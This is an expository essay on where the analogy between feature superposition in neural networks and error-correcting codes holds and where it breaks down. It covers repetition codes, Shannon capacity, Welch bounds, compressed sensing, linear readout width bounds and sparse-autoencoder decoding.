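# Where the comparison between neural feature storage and error-correcting codes breaks down

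## Error-correcting codes and the comparison with stored features

An error-correcting code is a way of writing messages so that a receiver can recover them even if they are damaged. Phones, hard drives and space probes depend on such codes. A similar-looking problem arises inside neural networks. Each layer of a network holds a fixed number of values, and there is good reason to think that many layers use overlapping representations to store more properties of the input than they have values. The overlap mixes the properties together, but later layers can often still separate them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what networks compute internally, describe this with the vocabulary of codes, noise and correction, some loosely and some quite literally.

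### A three-bit code

The simplest error-correcting code repeats each bit. To send one bit over a line that sometimes flips bits, the sender transmits 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. The original bit is the message, the three-bit string is the codeword, and the full list of codewords (only two here) is the codebook. The line is the channel, which in coding theory means whatever changes the codeword between sender and receiver. In a standard model of a channel, each bit flips independently with a fixed probability p, regardless of the codeword.

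This code uses only two of the eight possible three-bit strings, and this slack is called redundancy. If the receiver gets 010, at least one bit must have flipped, because 010 isn't in the codebook. The better guess is that 000 was sent, since it is one flip away from 010 and 111 is two flips away. The decoder, the procedure that recovers the message from the received string, is therefore a majority vote. It fails only when the channel flips at least two of the three bits, which happens with probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$. For p = 0.1, this is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a bit sent once.

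A code's minimum distance is the number of positions in which its two closest codewords differ, which is three here. A decoder that picks the nearest codeword always corrects any number of flips smaller than half the minimum distance. In this code, one flip leaves the string closer to the right codeword than to the wrong one, so the decoder recovers the message. Two flips leave it closer to the wrong codeword, and the majority vote outputs the wrong message without detecting the error.

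Repetition is an inefficient way to increase distance. Five copies bring the failure rate at p = 0.1 below 1%, but the sender now transmits five bits for each bit of message, and adding more copies to bring the failure rate towards zero also brings the rate of transmission towards zero. Better-designed codebooks need far fewer bits for the same protection. Richard Hamming, who invented the first error-correcting code in 1950, found one that encodes four message bits in seven and can correct any single flip, whereas repetition would need twelve bits.

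Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) showed that every noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate for reliable communication that depends on how noisy the channel is. At any fixed rate below capacity, codes exist whose probability of failure shrinks towards zero as the codewords get longer. Above capacity, no code achieves this. For a line that flips a tenth of its bits, the capacity is about 0.53 message bits per transmitted bit, so near-perfect communication requires codewords roughly twice as long as the messages. The theorem concerns typical noise and tolerates rare failures, whereas a code's minimum distance gives a guarantee against the worst case. The theorem also leaves open how to find a good code or decode one quickly.

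### Features that share dimensions

On the network side, a layer produces a list of d numbers, its activation vector h. The usual picture treats h as a weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i w_i$$

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Each of the m features has a value $f_i$, which is zero when the property is absent, and a feature direction $w_i$, the vector that the network adds to the activations in proportion to $f_i$. This is a hypothesis about what training produces, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Some well-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

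The simplest way to read feature i back out is a linear readout, which takes the inner product of h with $w_i$. If all directions have length one, this gives

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the correct value, and the remaining terms are interference. Each other active feature adds its own value times the overlap (the inner product) between its direction and the direction being read. Perpendicular directions have zero overlap and cause no interference, but d dimensions have room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores more than d features, some of their directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

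Superposition depends on the directions of features, and looking at single neurons can be misleading. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with two features on perpendicular directions. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each of the two neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, so a readout along them picks up no interference.

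Overlap would be ruinous if all features were active all the time, but most probably aren't. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that language models store information about people with a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors. Such people presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The sparsity level k, the largest number of features active on one input, is then far smaller than m, and most of the potential interference doesn't occur because the features that would cause it are inactive.

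The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Place three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Each pair has an overlap of −0.5. Suppose feature 1 is active with value 1 and the other two are absent, so that h is $w_1$. The three linear readouts are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first is correct, and the other two are false readings of absent features. If feature values are never negative, a ReLU can remove these false readings because both are negative. A ReLU, one of the most common nonlinear steps in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its output here is 1, 0, 0, which matches the original feature values. If feature 1 instead has any positive value t, the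 readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU leaves t, 0, 0.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn arrangements of this kind without anyone building them in. They trained a network to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it using the same directions, a constant offset for each feature and a ReLU. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the model with no ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were. Elhage and colleagues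 explain the difference by looking at inputs with a single active feature, which make up most of the nonempty inputs once features are rare enough. On those inputs negative interference causes no error, because the ReLU sets it to zero.

So far, the comparison with codes seems very good if feature directions are treated as codewords. The squared distance between two unit vectors with overlap c is 2 − 2c, so the three directions above are √3 apart, and no three points on the unit circle can all be further apart than that. An engineer who had to send three messages using two real numbers per signal and a fixed limit on energy would choose the same triangle. The ReLU seems to work like the majority vote, since it takes a contaminated reading and returns a clean one.

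### Who draws the comparison, and what they mean by it

The people who use this vocabulary have meant rather different things by it. Elhage and colleagues, whose paper set off much of the discussion, don't lean on error-correcting codes at all. Their stated parallel is to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. The feature values are the sparse vector and the d activations are the measurements. They also list four ways in which their toy model departs from that theory:

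- Compressed sensing recovers the vector by solving an optimization problem with general-purpose algorithms, while the toy model has a single network layer to do it with.
- Compressed sensing counts the nonzero entries. The toy model fixes the probability that each entry is zero.
- Compressed sensing requires the measurements to have a suitable structure. The toy model learns its directions, and it often ignores some features entirely to make others easier to recover.
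- Features in the toy model differ in importance, so accuracy on some of them is worth more than accuracy on others.

This setup has no noisy channel, since nothing random happens to h between the step that writes it and the step that reads it. When the paper introduces the term "noise" for the false readings, it puts it in quotation marks and offers "interference" as an alternative.

Their other parallel is to neural codes in neuroscience, where a code is the way a group of neurons represents a stimulus. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, a follow-up note by one of the same researchers, gives the example of sixteen objects made from four shapes in four colours. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object. A compositional code uses eight, one for each shape and each colour. A dense code uses only four, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, enough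 to give each object its own. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns. If features can combine freely, d on-off neurons can store only d of them. If no two items ever occur together, the same neurons can store exponentially many, but retrieving them takes a nonlinear decoder. Real features fall between these cases, since many combinations never occur, and superposition uses the patterns left free to store more features.

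This example is a reason to doubt the comparison with error correction. The dense code looks the most like a codebook, but it uses all sixteen patterns, so its minimum distance is one and flipping any single neuron turns one valid object into another. The repetition code protects its message by leaving six of its eight strings unused. Superposition fills such gaps with more features. In that respect it resembles data compression more than error correction, and it is closely related to compressed sensing. A network could still do both, because a list of feature values that is mostly zeros is highly redundant, and the network could use some of that redundancy for extra features and some for protection against errors. How a trained network divides it is an empirical question.

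Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, make the comparison by name. They treat the activations of a whole layer as a code and ask about its redundancy and its channel capacity. They also have a real source of random noise in mind: dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the neurons. A code with no redundancy, they argue, loses that fraction of its information again at every such layer, while a redundant code can carry a somewhat smaller amount intact through all of them. It's easy to miss that they don't credit this robustness to superposition. They attribute it to what they call a polysemantic code, in which neurons respond to several inputs but each input still has its own activation pattern. What they call a superposition code, in which inputs and patterns no longer match one to one, loses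 information to dropout just as a code with one neuron per input does. (Their definitions differ from the one in terms of directions given above, so the two uses of "superposition" don't line up exactly.)

A third meaning comes from Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. When a network computes with overlapping features and passes the results on to the next layer, each layer adds some error to the readings, and over many layers the error can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues prove that a network can limit this error by placing "error correction" layers between the computing layers. Each of these takes in a set of yes-or-no features and returns the same features with less interference. The network's own storage and computation produce the error, so there is again no channel. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*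 (2026) looks for signs of this kind of error correction in trained language models.

Other papers use the word "code" without claiming error correction. Shi and colleagues use it for the assignment of features to directions, a usage they take from sparse coding. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) similarly calls a trained set of directions an "overcomplete code", meaning that it has more directions than dimensions. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), which uses the term "feature channel coding", a feature's code is a set of neurons, and features interfere with each other when their sets overlap. Its example network has 16 neurons in its first layer and is trained on a logical formula with 8 clauses. Each clause could have had its own neuron, which would have avoided all interference, but the learned codes overlap anyway, so lack of room can't be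 the whole explanation in that case.

### The comparison as an argument

The strong version of the comparison is roughly that feature directions are codewords, interference is noise, and the network's nonlinear steps are a decoder, so the results of coding theory should carry over. A layer should have a capacity below which recovery is nearly perfect and above which it collapses. Feature directions should spread out as far as the space allows, and small disturbances to the activations should disappear instead of passing through to the output.

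Nobody cited above defends all of these predictions, but a reader told that networks use error-correcting codes would reasonably expect them. Together they require five premises, which can fail separately, and the predictions don't all depend on the same premises. For instance, sudden collapse at capacity requires random noise, discrete messages and a decoder that uses the whole received signal, while the spreading of directions mainly requires that training reward separation.

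1. The codebook keeps its codewords apart. A code designer picks strings for their distance from one another and ignores what the messages mean; 000 could just as well stand for 1. If training does likewise, the angle between two feature directions should carry no information about how the two features are related. Biology offers a reason for doubt. Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective*, examined codes modelled on neurons that each respond to a range of stimuli. These codes were highly redundant but poor at accurate error correction, and they caught up with random codes only when a small error was acceptable. On the other hand they reflected the distances between stimuli well, which the random codes did not. The authors suggest that weaker correction may be the price of a code that also has to represent how stimuli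 relate.

2. The disturbance is random noise. The channel in the repetition example flips bits with the same probability whatever the sender transmits. In the triangle there is no chance involved. Whenever feature 1 alone is active with value 1, the other two readings are −0.5, and anyone who knows the three directions can compute this in advance.

3. The messages are discrete. Nothing lies between 0 and 1, which is why a majority vote can restore a bit exactly. The features in Elhage and colleagues' toy model take any value from 0 to 1 when they are active. Suppose feature 1 has the value 0.6 and something pushes h by a further 0.1 along $w_1$. The readout becomes 0.7, a perfectly legitimate value, and nothing marks it as an error. Hänni and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming yes-or-no features, and they list this among the limitations of their work.

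4. The messages are unrelated to each other, or someone has compressed them first. Shannon treated the effect of noise and the savings available from the statistical structure of messages within one theory, and engineers commonly handle them as separate steps: first squeeze the predictable patterns out of the data, then add redundancy designed for the channel. Features in a network have had no such treatment. "This text is in French" and "this text mentions Paris" will tend to occur together, and Elhage and colleagues leave it as an open question how superposition changes when features are not independent.

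5. A decoder restores the message. The toy model satisfies this by construction, because its training penalizes any difference between the original feature values and the rebuilt ones. The main training objective of a language model is to predict the next token, and it doesn't ask any layer to reproduce a clean list of feature values. As Shi and colleagues note, a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to any particular accuracy. A rough reading, or one with a predictable bias, may be all that the next step of the computation needs.

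## What counts as message, codeword and decoder

The codewords in the three-bit code are obvious, but in a network the term could refer to either of two things. The codeword could be a single feature direction $w_i$. The codebook is then the list of m directions, and a message is a single feature. Or the codeword could be the whole activation vector h, which is the sum of all the active directions. A message is then a set of active features together with their values. When only one feature is active at a time, the two are practically the same vector, but with a hundred features active, they lead to very different answers about how many features fit into a layer.

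### A single direction as the codeword

A good codebook keeps its codewords apart, so if directions are codewords, the overlaps between them should be small. The Welch bound limits how small they can be. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, with m larger than d,

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

In a short derivation, Shi and colleagues write all the overlaps into an m-by-m matrix with ones on the diagonal. The vectors live in d dimensions, so this matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to m, the sum of the diagonal. If d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least $m^2/d$. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal accounts for m of that sum, which leaves at least $m(m-d)/d$ for the $m(m-1)$ entries off the diagonal. Their average square is therefore at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$,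 and the largest square can't be smaller than the average.

For the three directions at 120 degrees, m is 3 and d is 2, so the bound is $\sqrt{1/4}$ = 0.5, which is exactly the size of all the triangle's overlaps. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note that directions meet the bound only if all their overlaps are equally large and they cover the space evenly, which is often impossible. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.61, but the largest overlaps in the pentagon are 0.81 in size, and no other arrangement of five directions in the plane has a smaller maximum overlap.

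One might hope to escape the bound by reading feature i with some vector $b_i$ other than $w_i$. This doesn't work, as *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows: if every readout responds with strength 1 to its own feature, the same limit applies to the largest interference. The condition on strength matters. In the triangle, shrinking the three readout vectors to a tenth, a twentieth and a twentieth of their length brings the largest interference down to 0.05, but the signal shrinks along with it. (Trained directions turn out to sit further from the limit than random ones do.)

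When m is much larger than d, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$ and hardly depends on m. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, it's about 0.016. This suggests that adding directions barely increases the overlap, which is true up to an enormous number of directions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the general result that, for any fixed tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the number of directions that can fit without any two overlapping by more than ε grows exponentially in $\varepsilon^2 d$.

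A random construction shows that the number of directions can grow exponentially with the dimension d if their pairwise overlaps may be as large as a fixed tolerance ε. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) set each of a direction's d entries to $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ by coin flip. The overlap of two such directions is an average of d random signs, which mostly cancel, and the chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs among m directions, so the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is less than $m^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If m is no larger than $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, that chance is less than 1, so some outcome of the coin flips must give m directions that all meet the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, the argument guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about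 780 million in 8,192, because doubling d squares the number. This growth requires a fixed ε, because the exponent stops growing if ε shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

A code designer would want directions that are far apart, which isn't quite the same as wanting small overlap. Two opposite directions are as far apart as unit vectors can be, yet their overlap is −1, the worst possible value for a linear readout. Whether two directions make a good pair therefore depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so h is $f_1 - f_2$. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A ReLU applied to h and to −h returns both values exactly unless both features are present,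 in which case h and both readings are zero. For p = 0.01, this explains about 99% of the variance.

### The whole activation vector as the codeword

A passage can be in French, mention Paris and be a question all at once, so a layer normally has to carry many features together. If exactly k of m features are active, the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{m}{k} \approx \left(\frac{em}{k}\right)^k$$

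up to a comparatively small factor. With a million features and a hundred active, there are about $10^{442}$ sets. Naming one of them takes about 1,470 bits, compared with 20 bits for naming a single feature, and the values of the active features come on top.

A layer of 4,096 activations with eight bits each holds more than 32,000 bits, which is enough to list the active features by number if the format is unrestricted. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that such a list needs only about as many dimensions as there are active features, but that a slight error in a stored number could turn one feature into an unrelated one. The difficulty in a network is that h must be a sum of directions, which something later has to separate.

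Recovering feature values from a sum of vectors requires more than well-separated directions. The triangle has the best separation possible, but if all three features have the same value, the three vectors cancel and h is zero, just as if no feature were active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem by using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) give the same point in the plane, so no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours are present at a time, each point corresponds to only one combination of values.

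There is a counterpart to minimum distance for sums. Two feature lists with at most k nonzero entries each differ in at most 2k entries. Different messages therefore stay apart if the map from feature values to activations never squashes a list with 2k nonzero entries to almost nothing. Writing W for the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, the restricted isometry property makes this precise:

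$$(1-\delta)\,\|f\|^2 \ \le\ \|Wf\|^2 \ \le\ (1+\delta)\,\|f\|^2$$

for every f with at most 2k nonzero entries. Levine states the standard theorem from compressed sensing. If δ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, one can recover any f with at most k nonzero entries exactly, by taking all the lists that would produce the same h and choosing the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Random directions have the property with high probability once d is of order $k \log(m/k)$. For a million features with a hundred active, $k \log(m/k)$ is about 920, using natural logarithms and dropping the constant factor.

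This formula predicts that storing ten times as many features raises the figure from 920 to about 1,150, while having ten times as many active at once raises it to about 6,900. This comparison can't be stated with single directions as codewords, because k, the number of features active at once, doesn't appear there.

*Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (Barron and Joseph, 2010) describes a communication code built on the same plan. The sender picks k vectors from a list of random Gaussian vectors and transmits their sum. The message is the choice of vectors. To keep encoding simple, the list is divided into k equal sections, and the sender takes one vector from each. With a million vectors in a hundred sections of 10,000, each choice carries about 13.3 bits and the codeword about 1,330. The channel then adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate. Barron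 and Joseph prove that choosing the permitted sum closest to the received vector gives reliable communication at every rate below Shannon's capacity. *Sparse Superposition Codes with Binomial Dictionary are Capacity-Achieving with Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2025) shows that entries drawn from a binomial distribution also work, so the result doesn't require Gaussian vectors.

In this construction, the two candidates for the codeword are the same when there is a single section, because k is then 1 and every vector on the list is a codeword by itself. But a list with one section would need $2^{1330}$ vectors to carry the same message, while a list with a hundred sections needs only a million.

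These codes are the closest thing in communication to superposition, but their active vectors all have the same known coefficient, every permitted choice is equally likely, and the noise comes from the channel. Decoding the superposition code can still misidentify a small fraction of the vectors, so Barron and Joseph add a conventional error-correcting code, which removes these errors by permitting only choices that differ from each other in many sections. A network can't restrict its messages this way, because the text determines which features are active.

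The decoder makes a large difference even here. Checking all $2^{1330}$ sums for the closest one is infeasible, so Barron and Joseph developed a practical decoder in a companion paper, *Toward Fast Reliable Communication at Rates Near Capacity with Gaussian Noise* (2010). The decoder takes the inner product of the received vector with every vector on the list, accepts those above a threshold, subtracts them and repeats on what remains. With a signal twenty times as strong as the noise, the channel's capacity is about 2.2 bits per coordinate, but this decoder works only up to about 0.7 if all the vectors in the sum are equally strong. To get close to capacity with it, the sender has to make some of the vectors stronger than others.

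### What a linear readout can recover

The same dependence shows up in the triangle. Suppose at most two of its features are active, their values are never negative, and the actual values are 1, 0.2 and 0. The three linear readouts are then 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, and the ReLU turns them into 0.9, 0 and 0, which loses feature 2. But h lies between $w_1$ and $w_2$, so under these assumptions only those two features can have produced it, and solving two equations in two unknowns recovers 1 and 0.2 exactly from the activations.

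Garg and colleagues turn this into a distinction between two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation is the usual picture of h as a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a readout vector $b_i$ for which

$$|b_i \cdot h - f_i| < \varepsilon$$

on every permitted input. They take the permitted inputs to be all lists of values between −1 and 1 with at most k nonzero entries, and ask how large d must be for both claims to hold.

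The readout vectors don't have to equal the feature directions. Take $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which overlap by 0.6. The readouts $b_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1.25)$ recover both features without interference, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. To keep interference low, only the dot product of one feature's readout with another feature's direction has to be small. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example, in which they add one long vector to every feature direction and a different one to every readout. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, as do all the readouts, and each readout is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction. Every feature is still readable, with d of the same order as before. This can't happen if all the vectors must have length close to 1. Still, a small angle between two feature directions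 doesn't by itself show that a network will confuse the features.

Their upper bound on the necessary width uses the coin-flip directions with $b_i = w_i$. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features together contribute less than ε to any reading. Because the packing argument depends on the square of the tolerance, a tolerance of ε/k requires d of order $k^2 \log m$ for a fixed ε.

They also prove that no cleverer choice of directions and readouts does much better. At least on the order of

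$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions are necessary. One can't prove this by showing that some feature directions must overlap, since the construction with nearly parallel directions works perfectly well. The proof looks at the matrix of all products $b_i \cdot w_j$ instead:

1. The matrix has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon says that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, some entry off the diagonal exceeds ε/k in size.
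2. The same is true of the smaller matrix for any large enough group of features, here any m/(4k + 1) of them. Every such group contains a pair in which one feature interferes noticeably with the other's readout.
3. Now draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between each such pair. Turán's theorem, a classic result about graphs, implies that if every large group of points contains a connected pair, the graph must have many lines in total. Some feature's readout therefore picks up noticeable interference from at least 2k others.
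4. At least k of those 2k contributions have the same sign. Switch on exactly those k features at value 1, and the reading of a feature that is absent exceeds ε in size.

A real layer adds a bias (a constant offset) to its inner products and then applies an activation function such as a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that these additions barely help. For yes-or-no features, a layer whose output is positive exactly when a feature is present still needs a width of the same order, provided k is small enough compared with m. A bias shifts all the readings of a feature equally and an increasing function preserves their order, so neither can correct the error when some input without the feature gives a higher reading than some input with it. This is consistent with the example with two features in one dimension, where the ReLU improved the values but a simple threshold on h would have detected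 each feature just as well.

For a million features with a hundred active, $k^2 \log m$ is about 140,000, compared with 920 for compressed sensing. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the lower bound to the same case and get about 20,000. They note that a typical width of 4,096 is well above the figure for nonlinear recovery and far below the one for linear recovery.

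I would be wary of reading much into the absolute numbers.

With the constants restored and ε set to 0.5, the coin-flip construction needs more than two million dimensions, which is worse than giving each of the million features its own dimension. The lower bound holds only if ε exceeds $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{m}$, which is 2.24 here, larger than any feature's value. Only the growth with k carries over to other sizes, and it is roughly linear for compressed sensing and roughly quadratic for a linear readout.

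### Every input or most inputs

The quadratic growth also results from a very strict requirement, that one set of readouts work for every possible set of active features. Suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, where overlaps are typically about 1/64 in size, and one absent feature is being read. If a hundred other features chosen at random are active with value 1, their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a reading of about 0.16. If the active features are instead the hundred whose directions overlap most with the one being read, their contributions all add up, and the reading is about 6. Only one of the roughly $10^{442}$ possible sets is this bad for that feature, but a guarantee for every input has to cover it.

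Vompa drops the demand. The proof fixes one set of active features, draws the directions at random, and asks for all m readings to be within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Without any additional noise, it's enough to have

$$d \ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

This is of order $k \log m$, or about 1,400 in the worked case, ignoring constants. The $k$ is no longer squared, even though the decoder is still a linear readout.

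| Decoder | Which sets of active features | Order of d | m = 1,000,000, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization (compressed sensing) | every set | $k \log(m/k)$ is enough | 920 |
| Linear readout (Vompa) | one fixed set, random directions, high probability | $k \log m$ is enough | 1,400 |
| Linear readout (Garg and colleagues) | every set | $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ is necessary | 20,000 |
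| Linear readout (Garg and colleagues) | every set | $k^2 \log m$ is enough | 140,000 |

Constants matter for typical inputs too. With ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions, a rough calculation with Gaussian interference suggests that about 700 of the million absent features would read above 0.5 on a typical input, compared with only a hundred features that are present. A linear readout at that width would therefore get the vast majority of features right, but most of the features above the threshold would be absent from the input.

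Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same split for a readout with a bias and a ReLU. The readout identifies the active set with high probability for k up to order $d/\log m$, provided that yes-or-no features are active at random and their directions are evenly spread with small overlaps. A guarantee for every set holds only for k up to order $\sqrt{d}$. One of their examples has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, and every overlap has size 1/7. Their theorem guarantees success for every set of up to three features but not for larger sets, yet they show an input with six active features that the readout gets right.

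In these results, "typical" assumes that which features are active is unrelated to how the directions are arranged. Training can violate this assumption, because features that often occur together may end up with directions whose interference adds up instead of cancelling.

### The decoder in a trained network

The next layer of a network takes inner products with the activations, adds biases and applies an activation function. If it reads directly from h, the relevant codeword is the whole activation vector, and the decoder is a linear readout plus biases and an activation function, which barely help. The compressed-sensing width is then the wrong figure for capacity, because a single layer cannot search through feature lists for the sparsest explanation. Of the two linear figures, the one for typical inputs seems closer to what training optimizes, since training minimizes average loss and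 a feature combination that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing to it. The worst-case figure matters when someone deliberately searches for bad combinations.

Even the typical figure requires more readings than a single layer can use. Garg and colleagues note that a layer with a few thousand neurons has only a few thousand readouts, so it can't extract a million features one by one. It only needs whatever its computation depends on, and errors in the other readings do no harm at that layer.

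Several layers together might decode better than one. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers can implement iterative decoding, in which each step improves the previous estimate. If language models do this, they could pack features too densely for any single linear readout to recover. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative. Because of this possibility, though, a feature may still be present when a linear probe (a linear readout that researchers fit to activations) fails to find it.

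Researchers who want to know what a network represents are a separate decoder, but unlike a receiver in coding theory, they don't have the codebook. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions. Its standard encoder is a one-step readout. Vompa tried replacing it with iterative encoders on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. The one-step encoder raised the loss by 0.100. An iterative encoder that picks out one direction at a time and subtracts it raised the loss by 0.041, but one that adjusts all the values jointly raised it by 0.132 after sixteen steps. Vompa attributes the difference to the few very large values in language model activations, which the subtracting method can remove before they distort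 the smaller ones.

A better decoder doesn't help much if the codebook is wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data, where they knew the true directions, to test combinations of features that had not occurred together in training. An iterative decoder recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true directions. It did worse with the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned, because many of them were substantially wrong.

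## A codebook found by training rather than designed

Even with the right directions, a decoder's accuracy is limited by how well separated those directions are. A code designer can choose codewords for separation alone, but a network's directions come from gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss. The directions therefore end up well separated only to the extent that separation lowers the loss.

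### What the loss rewards

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\right]$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the network's reconstruction of feature i and $c_i$ is the importance that the experimenters assigned to it. Frequency doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters just as much, because the loss is an average over inputs. If the network ignores feature i and always outputs zero for it, this costs $c_i$ times the average of $f_i^2$. Ignoring a feature that is active on one input in a million therefore costs a thousandth as much as ignoring an equally important one that is active on one input in a thousand (if both take similar values when active). Storing the rare feature in a crowded layer also has a cost, since its readout picks up interference whenever the common features that overlap with it are active. For a rare enough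 feature this cost can exceed the benefit, and the network does better to drop it.

Frequency also affects how the network should arrange the features it keeps. Suppose there are three features in two dimensions, exactly one of them is active on each input, with value 1, and the readout is linear. In the triangle, the other two readings are both −0.5, so the squared errors add up to 0.5 whichever feature is active. Another option is to give feature 1 an axis of its own and put features 2 and 3 in opposite directions along the other axis. Feature 1 then causes no errors, while features 2 and 3 each cause an error of −1 in the other's readout. If all three are equally common, the squared error averages 0.67 and the triangle is better. But if feature 1 is the active one on 80% of inputs, the average falls to 0.2, and the triangle is still at 0.5. The break-even point is 50%. (A ReLU would remove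 all of these errors, since they are negative, but similar trade-offs return once two features are active together.)

Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that in trained toy models, the directions of equally frequent features sometimes end up close to an arrangement like the triangle, where all overlaps have the same size. When the frequencies differ, only the directions of the relatively frequent features come close to such an arrangement.

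In a language model, a feature's importance depends on how much it helps to predict the next token, averaged over the training text, not on a designer's choice. Some communication codes also treat parts of a message unequally, giving extra protection to those whose loss would do the most damage, such as a header. But an engineer decides which parts those are, and even the least protected part is normally sent, while a network may not store a rare feature at all.

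### Leverage, or how much room a feature has

One way to test whether training separates features is to compare the overlaps in a trained network with the smallest possible overlaps. For $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$, which *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* calls the rank-trace floor. The Welch bound on the largest overlap follows from this limit. The paper argues that the distance from the floor measures only how unequally the features share the available dimensions, so closeness to it is not, as researchers have thought, a sign that training finds efficient arrangements.

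The measure of a feature's share is its leverage. With W again for the matrix of feature directions, the leverage of feature i is

$$h_i = w_i^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} w_i$$

The leverage $h_i$ of feature i lies between 0 and 1. Among linear readouts that respond with strength 1 to feature i, the smallest possible total squared interference from the other features, each at value 1, is $1/h_i - 1$. This total is 0 for a feature with leverage 1, 1 for leverage 1/2, and 15 for leverage 1/16.

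The leverages always add up to d. Their average is therefore d/m whatever the directions are, and one feature can only have more if others have less. If every feature gets its best readout, the ratio of the average squared interference to the floor is

$$R = \frac{d}{m(m-d)}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{h_i} - m\right)$$

R is 1 when all leverages are equal and greater than 1 otherwise. This is because 1/h rises more when one leverage falls than it drops when another rises by the same amount. In the triangle, each feature has leverage 2/3 and R is 1. If feature 1 has its own axis and the other two share one, the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and R is 4/3.

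But the second arrangement was better when feature 1 was active most of the time. The floor weights all features equally and the loss doesn't, so a network can be well above the floor and still suit its data.

Random directions also come very close to the floor. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* generated seven sets of random Gaussian directions, with between 4.5 and 85.3 directions per dimension, and found ratios from 1.0000 to 1.0005. With so many random directions, hardly any feature gets much more or less than its share. A network could therefore have a ratio near 1 without learning anything about how to arrange its features.

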